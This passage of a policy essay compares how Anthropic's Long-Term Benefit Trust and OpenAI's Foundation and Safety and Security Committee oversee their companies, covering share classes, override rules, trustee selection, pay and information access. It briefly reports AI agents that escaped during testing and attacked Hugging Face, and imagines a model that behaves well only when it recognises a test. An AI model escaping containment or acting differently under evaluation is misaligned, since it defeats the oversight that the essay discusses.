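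The trust would probably be strongest in this period. It would still elect most of the board, and its opponents would no longer start with half of the votes. Under an 85% rule, they would have to persuade a very large number of separate investors, many of whom wouldn't vote.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share to end or change hands. The Standard quotes the filing's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit even if someone not bound by the mission acquired the share. But directors of a PBC have so much discretion that these provisions would restrain them far less than a trust that could replace them.

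If Class T ended after Class F, ordinary stockholders would elect every director. A buyer seeking control would have to win at two annual meetings to replace a majority of the staggered board. That would delay a takeover by about a year, and afterwards only the company's PBC status would distinguish it from an ordinary listed company with a staggered board.

### The cases for and against founder control

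Founder control of Anthropic makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder. A rival or a government-backed fund that bought most of the Class A shares still couldn't outvote the founders, which is valuable if Anthropic's technology is as dangerous as the company believes. This is a better argument for the arrangement than Anthropic's description of its seven founders in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which deserves little weight because it is self-praise.

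The founders also have a record of staying together since they left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The article also reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which should reduce the influence of money on their votes. Power shared among seven people is also less erratic than power held by one. The article contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose IPO concentrated control in Elon Musk.

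The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Seven people who have worked together for years, and who left the same company over similar concerns, are likely to make the same mistakes. Their loyalty to one another helps when investors push them to cut corners, but it is a problem if the chief executive is cutting corners himself, because Class F would work as a check only if four of his closest colleagues opposed him.

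The Straits Times also mentions Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. For years the company had resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Nobody can know whether listening to them would have prevented the harm. But the case shows the risk of making outside votes irrelevant, because stockholders sometimes notice a danger that insiders have reasons to ignore. Anthropic warns in its own filing that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other stockholders.

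The most serious objection is specific to Anthropic, whose trust exists to hold the company's leaders to their mission when that requires sacrifices. Class F gives those same leaders the largest block of votes, so if that block counts in an override, the founders are judging the body that is supposed to check them. Founder control seems better than control by ordinary investors at protecting against takeovers and short-term pressure, but worse than an independent body at protecting against the founders' own errors. A designer can keep the benefit and avoid most of the drawback by letting the founders block changes to the trust but not counting their votes toward approving one.

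### Writing a safer override

An override should let stockholders fix a failing trust without making it easy to punish one that works. A high voting threshold isn't enough to ensure this, because 85% of stockholders may be just as angry at trustees who protected the public as at trustees who neglected their work.

A delay helps more. The agreement could require two votes at least a year apart, with the trustees keeping their full powers in between. By the second vote, a dispute over one postponed release would have ended, but stockholders would still have reason to act if the trustees had been useless for years. A year is a long time to keep trustees who are doing real damage, so the agreement can also allow a court to remove a trustee quickly for dishonesty, incapacity or a serious breach of duty.

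It also makes sense to set different rules for amending different clauses. Stockholders and trustees might together be able to change the length of a trustee's term by simple majorities. Taking away a board seat, cancelling the share or narrowing the trust's purpose should need the consent of the trustees or of someone outside the company who gains nothing from the change. The same rule should apply to any merger, conversion or bylaw with the same effect, because otherwise the company's lawyers will use whichever method is easiest.

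The drafters of a private purpose trust have to find that outsider themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit parent had less choice because two state attorneys general already had authority over its charitable assets.

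## Putting a nonprofit in control of the company

A charity controls a business the way any parent company does, by holding shares or special rights that let it choose the directors, but it has much less freedom in how it uses that control. An ordinary parent company can close or sell a subsidiary whenever this benefits its own shareholders. A charity's directors must use the business, like the charity's other assets, for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't.

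A charity can own a minority of the stock and still appoint the whole board. Its right to choose directors and its claim on profits are charitable assets, and it can't simply give either away. Fortune (2024) reported that some experts expected OpenAI's nonprofit to receive fair market value for any assets it transferred to its for-profit subsidiaries, and raised the question of what giving up control of those subsidiaries would be worth. That is hard to answer because nobody trades the right to stop the release of an AI model. An attorney general may find it easier to insist that a charity keep its control than to price it.

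### The tax limit on foundations that own businesses

American tax law divides charities into private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, and public charities, which usually have broader support. In 1969 Congress limited the stakes that private foundations could hold in businesses, because it suspected that some owners were putting their companies into foundations to save tax while keeping control and giving little to charity.

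Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code limits a private foundation and its insiders, such as large donors and their families, to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift normally has five years to get below the limit. After that it owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess shares, and 200% if it still doesn't sell them in time.

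Congress added an exception in 2018, largely for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation can own a business outright if it holds all the voting stock, didn't buy it, and receives all of the business's net operating income. The business must also be independent of the foundation's large donors, and most of the foundation's directors must be neither directors nor officers of the business.

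The limit does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is a public charity. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as one after the 2025 restructuring, which some commentators thought had turned it into a private foundation.

If the Foundation lost its public charity status, its stake of about 26% would put it over the 20% limit, even without counting its special voting rights. The 2018 exception wouldn't help, because outside investors share in the profits and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation would also have to pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, which public charities don't have to do, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. A tax filing valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report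 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Five per cent of that is more than $8 billion, compared with the roughly $41 million in grants the nonprofit awarded that year.

Founders who want to copy OpenAI's design should therefore settle the charity's tax status before they bring in investors, especially if most of its money comes from one rich donor. A non-charitable purpose trust like the LTBT avoids the problem because the limit applies to charities.

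### From research nonprofit to recapitalisation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders expected to pay for the research with donations, but the cost of computing grew too fast. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT model two years earlier. This figure comes from OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general.

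In 2019 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that capped its investors' returns. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and could receive up to 100 times that amount, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

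The caps on investors' returns mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. A hundredfold return on $1 billion is $100 billion, so investors would have taken most of the gains from an ordinary success.

Investors wanted a more conventional structure. Mint reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted to a structure without profit caps. That December, OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business while the nonprofit focused on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and said the nonprofit would stay in control (Fortune, 2025).

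The recapitalisation, which exchanged the old ownership interests for new ones and ended the profit caps, took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion. OpenAI says Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not announce how many shares the warrant covers. The tax filing lists rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, and these rights are probably the warrant.

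The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but its holders have almost no vote.

The large stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in the decisions it oversees, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. If delaying a model cut OpenAI Group's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the shares it held at the end of 2025, money it could otherwise spend on curing diseases. The warrant may strengthen this interest, because it pays off only if the share price rises enough by a deadline. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), this could bias the Foundation's safety committee, the SSC, when it decides on releases.

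### What the restructuring agreements require

The two attorneys general secured largely the same commitments. The table lists the main ones as they appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Condition | What it obliges | Who can act on a breach | When it lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the board | Only the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation, as holder of the Class N stock; the attorneys general | If the Foundation gives up its Class N stock |
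| Mission first on safety | On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general | No end date |
| SSC's powers | OpenAI Group needs the committee's approval for actions relating to safety and security, and the committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with OpenAI Group; the attorneys general | No end date |
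| Chair's access | The SSC's chair stays off OpenAI Group's board but can attend all its meetings and see its papers | The Foundation; the attorneys general | No end date |
| A second separate director | One more Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board from 28 October 2026 at the latest | The attorneys general | No end date |
| Notice | The Foundation tells California's attorney general 21 days before it consents to certain major changes | California's attorney general | No end date |

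The California memorandum as a whole ends only if the attorney general and the nonprofit both agree in writing. This protects its conditions better than a contract between two companies would, but voters elect the attorney general, and a successor who found the conditions a nuisance could agree to drop them.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the attorney general would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply. The parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so if OpenAI Group broke a condition, the attorney general would naturally sue the nonprofit. Its directors would then have to use their control of the company to correct the breach. Users, employees and campaigners can't sue under the memorandum.

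Delaware's attorney general has a further basis for going to court because she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Appointing and removing directors

Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but both the Foundation and shareholders can remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes both powers as exclusive to the Foundation, although Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI Group's charter that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

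Removing directors would have been difficult for the other shareholders at the time of the recapitalisation. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted against removal, they needed about 90% of the votes from their combined 74% stake, which they couldn't reach without Microsoft. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacements. Removal gets easier as OpenAI Group issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls. Even an unsuccessful campaign might make a director hesitate over an expensive delay.

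The memorandum also blocks several ways a company can undo a special share. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its material assets or issue more Class N stock. It also can't create other shares with a vote on directors, except in some acquisitions. The Foundation must approve any change to the charter or bylaws that would disproportionately hurt it as the Class N holder, including changes made through a merger.

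These rights protect the Foundation from other shareholders but not from its own directors, who can approve any of these changes. The memorandum also leaves the directors free to give up the Class N stock altogether.

### Putting the mission first in safety decisions

A PBC's directors normally have to balance competing interests, but OpenAI Group's charter removes that balancing for safety and security issues. Suppose holding back a model for three months would cost stockholders $5 billion. The directors may not consider that loss if they are waiting because testers think the model is dangerous, but the ordinary balancing applies if they are waiting because the product isn't polished enough.

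The rule is stricter than anything in Delaware's PBC statute, but directors can still find reasons to consider money. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that without more capital, the organisation would fall behind companies with no charitable commitment, and so be less able to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A director could make the same argument for releasing the model. She would be treating the $5 billion as a means to the mission, and it would be hard to prove in court that she really had the stockholders in mind.

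The agreements also leave "safety and security" largely undefined. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

The mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation has not changed. Mint reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, which may reflect the company's priorities but doesn't change the legal mission.

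OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but points out that the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

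### The SSC's formal powers

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so its members decide on releases as directors of a charity and in that role owe no duty to OpenAI Group's investors. They can require changes to a model or stop its release even if its measured risks fall below the thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. Without this power, the company could avoid a veto by setting high thresholds.

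The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 defines the committee's wider authority, which covers safety processes for "model development and deployment". That wording seems broad enough to include tests and training runs as well as public releases. Authority over tests matters because the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during testing. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not published the contract's terms or the resolution by September, so outsiders didn't know which decisions the company had to bring to the committee.

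The Foundation and OpenAI Group can amend the contract between themselves. They must promptly send any material amendment to California's attorney general, and the Foundation must tell him in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but neither duty gives him a veto. Because the two sides have mostly the same directors, the contract's security depends on those directors' commitment to it, unless an attorney general is willing to sue.

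The chair has to be more independent than the other members. The first chair under the agreements is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He has no seat on OpenAI Group's board but can attend every meeting of the board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. He can therefore hear the commercial case for a release he may have to oppose, but he won't learn of a problem this way if staff never report it to the board. The agreements let every other member of the SSC sit on both boards, so members with duties to OpenAI Group could outvote him.

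The Foundation has an unusually strong claim to resources. OpenAI Group must give it the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Anthropic, by contrast, can refuse clearly unreasonable requests from its trustees. OpenAI's rule is better for an overseeing body that wants to hire its own experts, but only if the Foundation's directors are willing to ask for the resources.

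Fan and Nguyen propose in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee would ordinarily belong to the company's own board. The SSC belongs to a separate charity, which gives its members a clearer duty to the public and gives the attorneys general a way to enforce it.

### Separate directors and notice of changes

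By 28 October 2026, a second Foundation director had to be serving only on the Foundation's board. Under California's memorandum, this must be a "current" director, so recruiting a newcomer might not be enough. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had added two people to both boards but had not yet named the second separate director. Even if OpenAI complies fully, the two boards can still overlap heavily, because the agreements require only two separate directors, whatever the size of the Foundation's board.

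The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period doesn't start until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

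Three weeks gives the attorney general, who can't block a change himself, enough time to ask a judge for an emergency order. The list doesn't name giving up the Class N stock, although that would presumably count as a change of control. It also doesn't name deleting the rule on safety decisions, although that would break another part of the memorandum. It would have been safer to name both.

The attorney general also gets information routinely. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

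### The dispute over the restructuring

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written against OpenAI's first proposal, distinguishes OpenAI's charitable purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, from building AGI. It argues that control over how AGI is developed was the nonprofit's main means of pursuing that purpose, and that no amount of money for hospitals or schools could replace it.

In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers answered a different petition, from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They argued that the nonprofit was not becoming a business, since it would keep control of the PBC. They said its charitable assets were mainly its interests in the for-profit subsidiary, and that it had not diverted them to private use. When it transferred assets to the subsidiary in 2019, according to the lawyers, it received a stake that an independent valuation put at fair market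 value. They also denied that profits for employees and investors made the arrangement improper, and compared it to the Mozilla Foundation's control of the company that makes the Firefox browser.

They wrote that OpenAI needed to change because its unusual structure had led many potential investors to decline to take part in recent funding rounds. The investors who did take part had made their money conditional on changing the structure.

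The claim about investors is believable, given the terms of the 2024 funding, but the claim about control is true only in a narrow sense. The nonprofit's board used to have authority over the whole business. It now chooses the people who have that authority and can block a limited set of decisions. The letter also said that directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, with no exception for safety. The October agreements added that exception, which suggests that the attorneys general won a meaningful concession during the extra months of negotiation.

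Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she had focused on keeping the safety mission ahead of financial interests, preserving the nonprofit's control, and getting the nonprofit a fair deal in money and access to technology. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Jennings contrasted the new structure with OpenAI's original proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. She said much less about how the new structure compared with the one it replaced.

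Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The nonprofit had lost its management-level control, its claim to profits above the caps, and the right to govern AGI, a right OpenAI had once explicitly reserved for it.

It is harder to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Its old equity stake was reportedly about 2%, so the Foundation is far richer than before if OpenAI is an ordinary success. But it may be worse off if AGI produces trillions of dollars in profit, because under the old caps, which were meant for that extreme case, nearly all of the profit would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Outsiders can't check this without the full terms of the warrant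 and the old caps.

Not For Private Gain seems right that the attorneys general turned a plan to end nonprofit control into one that kept the most important part of it, but also that a charity that already had full control needed a very good reason to accept less. OpenAI's need for capital may have been such a reason, but that need doesn't explain why investors' interests should count in decisions that aren't about safety but could still harm the public.

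### Appointing every director or electing a majority

Electing four of seven directors gives as much control as appointing all seven if every director attends and a simple majority decides. It can give less when a seat is empty or a decision needs more than a simple majority. Anthropic's trust can lose its majority when a seat is empty. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints every director, so an empty seat can't shift power to a rival group.

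Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive takes a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The report relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation can still meet the two-thirds requirement because it can replace any director who votes no, whereas a trust with four of seven directors would be one vote short of the five needed.

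To do so, however, most of the Foundation's directors would have to act against a board on which they also sit. If, as directors of OpenAI Group, they have already refused to dismiss the chief executive, they are unlikely to change their minds as directors of the Foundation. Anthropic's trustees have less power over the board, but they are separate people from the directors they elect, so they don't have to vote on their own performance.

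If the overseeing body elects only a majority of the board, there is also room for directors chosen by others. They hear the same discussions and can object if the overseeing body's own directors are careless or abuse their position. OpenAI's investors have no director of their own and must rely on their power to remove a director by a two-thirds vote. A designer who doesn't fully trust the overseeing body might give it a secure majority instead of every seat, leave the other seats to stockholders, and add a veto like the SSC's for the few decisions that can't wait for a change of directors.

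## Choosing the members and giving them information

A right to elect directors or veto a release is useful only if the people who hold it are willing to use it against the company's wishes and learn about decisions in time to affect them. Both conditions depend on details that get less attention than share classes do, such as who can decline to reappoint a member and when members receive test results.

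### Who chooses the members

The company usually chooses the first members of an overseeing body, because there are no sitting members to do it. Anthropic says its board picked the LTBT's first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. A company will naturally pick people who already think well of it. That may be unavoidable at the start, but it does more damage if the company also fills later vacancies, because it can then replace a difficult member with a more agreeable one when the member's term ends.

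Letting sitting members choose their successors solves this problem. The LTBT works this way, and Morley and colleagues compare it to the board of a nonprofit hospital. The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose one another. But under this method, nobody outside can correct a body that has stopped doing its job. Members also tend to choose people they know, and a body that loses its only expert in a subject may struggle to replace her because the remaining members cannot tell a good candidate from a mediocre one.

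Outsiders could appoint some or all of the members instead. A member appointed by a group of universities or a state official would not owe her seat to the company or her colleagues. But outside appointers have their own interests. In 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic's technology at the Pentagon and temporarily banned the company from selling its best models to foreigners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. If federal officials had also been able to appoint trustees, they would have had another way to pressure the company, whether or not the pressure made anyone safer.

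A mixture of these methods seems better than any one alone. For example, sitting members could fill three of five seats and choose the other two from a shortlist drawn up by organisations that take no money from the company. No single appointer could capture the body, and the shortlist would bring in candidates the members had never met.

### The LTBT's trustees since 2023

The LTBT's trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Nine people had served by late October 2026.

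| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation | 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Runs RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Runs Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
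| Zach Robinson | Ran Effective Ventures US, then the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court, then president of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | July 2026 | Still serving |
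| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | Still serving |

The trust has five voting seats, and they have not all been full since Matheny left. He stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left four months later to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust then had three members for about 14 months, and in that time it gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

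The trust fell back to three members in January 2026, when Cuéllar joined and the terms of Bahl and Robinson ended (Anthropic, 2026). Bernanke was appointed as the fourth member on 9 July, according to Reuters. Cuéllar's departure in August reduced the number to three, and it returned to four when Stubbs joined on 21 October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) notes that one seat was still open.

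A trust with three trustees can still elect directors, but if a simple majority is enough, two of them can decide who sits on the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. Vacancies also make it riskier to let trustees choose new trustees, because fewer people make the choice. On the other hand, Shah is the only remaining trustee chosen by the company, and the other three were chosen by trustees.

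One-year terms let the trustees drop a colleague who does no work, but they could also drop one who asks too many awkward questions. If their duty to consult the company about new trustees also covers reappointments, management can comment each year on the people who are supposed to check it. Shah, chair since June 2023, must have gone through at least three renewals. Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, partly so that a president can't quickly replace those who resist him. A single term of five or six years, with one trustee's term ending each year, would give the LTBT some of the same protection. It would also keep a useless trustee in place for longer, so the LTBT would need a procedure for removing trustees who neglect the job.

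### Pay and conflicts of interest

Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair gets another $25,000, according to Financial Express. The pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or on what the company does, and trustees can't buy or hold its shares.

These strong rules remove the most obvious reason to go easy on the company, because a trustee who delays a model loses nothing when the share price falls. But $400,000 is a lot for work that people do alongside full-time jobs, and a trustee with a one-year term may not want to risk losing it. A longer term would also ease that worry.

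This protection from financial incentives covers the trustees but not the directors they elect, who vote on whether to delay a release. Under a policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, directors who aren't employees will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, starting with the 2027 annual meeting. In 2023 Anthropic itself listed pay in shares among the things that push directors towards shareholders' interests. It could easily have avoided this problem by paying the trust's directors entirely in cash.

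A ban on owning shares also leaves other ties in place, and three trustees illustrate them.

The clearest case is Cuéllar, who planned to return to Stanford to lead a research centre in the summer of 2026 when he joined the trust that January. In August he instead became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, and Cuéllar was one of only three trustees when Vas Narasimhan joined the board in April. The trust could prevent this by barring trustees from working for Anthropic until two years after they leave the trust. Such a rule might deter a few candidates, but most people of this standing could work elsewhere.

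Stubbs came from Harvard, one of Anthropic's customers. As an adviser on AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped secure access to Claude and other models for the faculty's members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Harvard announced on 1 October that he was giving up that role, but he remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. He could deal with this minor conflict of interest by sitting out any discussion of which company's models Harvard should use.

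Shah's position is more awkward because he will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the trust. Kahn reports that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into the fund, which will give money to philanthropic organisations and possibly to people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to it. At a valuation of $2 trillion, those shares would be worth about $100 billion. Shah wouldn't own the shares, but the amount he could help give away would rise and fall with their price. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a larger scale. The simplest solution would be for nobody to hold both jobs.

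### Whether the trust has moved away from AI safety

In October 2026 thezvi described the LTBT as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The list of trustees mostly supports this, although the trust was never as technical as the criticism might suggest. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano was a career AI safety researcher. Matheny came from security policy, and the others ran organisations in global health or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The trust lost its one safety researcher in 2024 and two people from charities in 2026, and gained experience in security, law, economics and physics.

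Anthropic has given reasons for the newer appointments. It said Fontaine, who had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, could help the trust with AI's growing effect on global security. Bernanke was appointed to help with its effect on jobs and the economy, and Anthropic says he will also contribute to the company's economic research. Nobody has similarly explained why the trust should go without an AI safety researcher, though the prospectus still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to have expertise.

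The earlier example of the model whose testers are uneasy shows what each mix of members offers. A safety researcher might read the testers' report and notice that the tests would miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Bernanke probably wouldn't notice this, but he has run a large institution through a crisis and may be better at working out what to do once somebody has explained the problem. His reputation also doesn't depend on Anthropic, so ignoring him would embarrass the company. Fontaine could judge what a hostile government might do with a stolen copy of the model.

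AI safety researchers can have conflicts of interest as trustees, because the field is small and many people in it have friends at Anthropic or might want to work there. Eminent generalists are usually more detached, but they need someone to explain what a test result means, and the people best able to do that often work for the company.

The best argument for the present mix of trustees is that they can hire technical advisers but must themselves be willing to stand up to a chief executive. The argument is weaker when none of the trustees knows enough to judge the advice. Stubbs helps here, since he has spent his career weighing difficult evidence and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, but he isn't an AI researcher.

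The gap on the trust also matters more because the board has a similar one. The Standard reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because he trained as a doctor and knows how a regulated industry tests dangerous products. But if he and Liddell misunderstand a technical report, the trustees may well misunderstand it too. Giving the fifth seat to an AI safety researcher with no ties to Anthropic would do more good than adding another distinguished generalist.

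### Directors on both of OpenAI's boards

At OpenAI, the main question about independence is how many of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. At the end of 2025, seven of the eight did. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. By September 2026 OpenAI had added two people to both boards, which would make it nine of ten if nobody had left in the meantime.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the 28 October 2026 deadline for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. This could be checked by comparing the two boards' lists of directors for that date, since at least two of the Foundation's directors should not be on OpenAI Group's list. Even if OpenAI complied, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would still sit on both boards and could outvote the other two on anything.

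The SSC has the same problem. When OpenAI made it independent of management in September 2024, its other three members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three took seats on OpenAI Group's board in the restructuring.

Overlap does have one advantage, which is that someone who attends OpenAI Group's board meetings knows what the company is planning, while a director who sits only on the Foundation's board has to find out some other way. The second separate director would need the access to those meetings that Kolter has as the SSC's chair. Otherwise she would be independent but know much less than her colleagues.

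### What the trustees and the SSC learn, and when

Anthropic's trustees get much of their information under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing its models and deciding what protections they need. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to share test results promptly with the board and the trust.

The second version, from October 2024, required the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy to send the board and the trust any decision to train or release a model, along with the report behind it and any feedback from experts, before acting on it. This was useful because the trustees would have the evidence before the model was released. But the rule set no minimum notice period, so the company could have complied by sending everything on the morning of the release.

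Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work. The trustees get regular safety briefings. They can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and they approve the choice of reviewers. The right to ask for a review is probably the most valuable one in the policy for trustees who aren't AI specialists, because it gives them an expert opinion that management didn't write. But regular reports are less closely tied to individual releases than the old reports, which each covered a single decision. If a report comes out in March and the company finishes a much stronger model in May, the trustees need the new results in May.

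All these versions share a weakness, because the company's board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, who have no veto. The trustees' separate agreement with Anthropic is firmer. According to Morley and colleagues, it covers information as well as resources, though the company can withhold some things, such as customers' confidential information. That exception is sensible, but it could keep the trustees from seeing the best evidence of a model's dangers if that evidence were a customer's record of what the model had done. The agreement could let the trustees, or an expert bound to secrecy, read such records with the names removed.

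A right to request documents helps trustees only if they know the documents exist. If testers write a memo about their concerns and their manager leaves it out of the trustees' briefing, the trustees have no reason to request it. Testers should therefore be able to write to the trustees without going through the chief executive.

OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety tests for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release. Timing is less of a problem for the SSC than for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), because the SSC has the right to halt a release until it has enough information.

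| | LTBT | SSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular reports | Safety briefings and Risk Reports | Technical assessments and monitoring of released models |
| Notice of big decisions | Advance notice of certain actions that the charter lists | Company leaders brief it before major releases |
| Access to the company's board | None of its own | The chair can attend every meeting and see the papers |
| Asking for more | Can request anything reasonably appropriate, with exceptions | The Foundation can demand the staff and research access it reasonably needs |
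| Ability to wait for an answer | Depends on the directors it elects | Can withhold approval |

Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the trustees may know things that investors don't, such as that the company is about to delay a major model. They aren't allowed to own the shares, so they can't trade on this information, but they could get into trouble under securities law if they warned the public. The trust agreement should state when trustees may speak publicly, so that they don't have to work it out during an emergency.

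### Staff, money and technical advice

Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. At current rates, the trustees' pay would account for about $1 million of that, leaving more than $7 million, enough for a small permanent staff, lawyers and several technical experts. On an annual basis, the trust's budget is more than half that of Meta's Oversight Board, which was about $20 million. But Anthropic hasn't named any staff in its announcements of new trustees, and the total doesn't show whether the money went to experts, legal work on the IPO or something else.

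The OpenAI Foundation has far more money, and OpenAI Group must lend it staff at no charge. These staff know the systems well, but they return to their old managers afterwards, and an employee may hesitate to write a report that delays her own team's model. The Foundation can afford to hire a few experts who don't have that worry. The SSC has one advantage over the LTBT, which is that its chair is a professor of machine learning and can judge whether the company's testers have asked the right questions.

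Anthropic has also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and examine its models. The evaluators could be very useful to the trustees if they can report directly to them. If they report only to management, the trustees would get the findings secondhand.

### Warning signs

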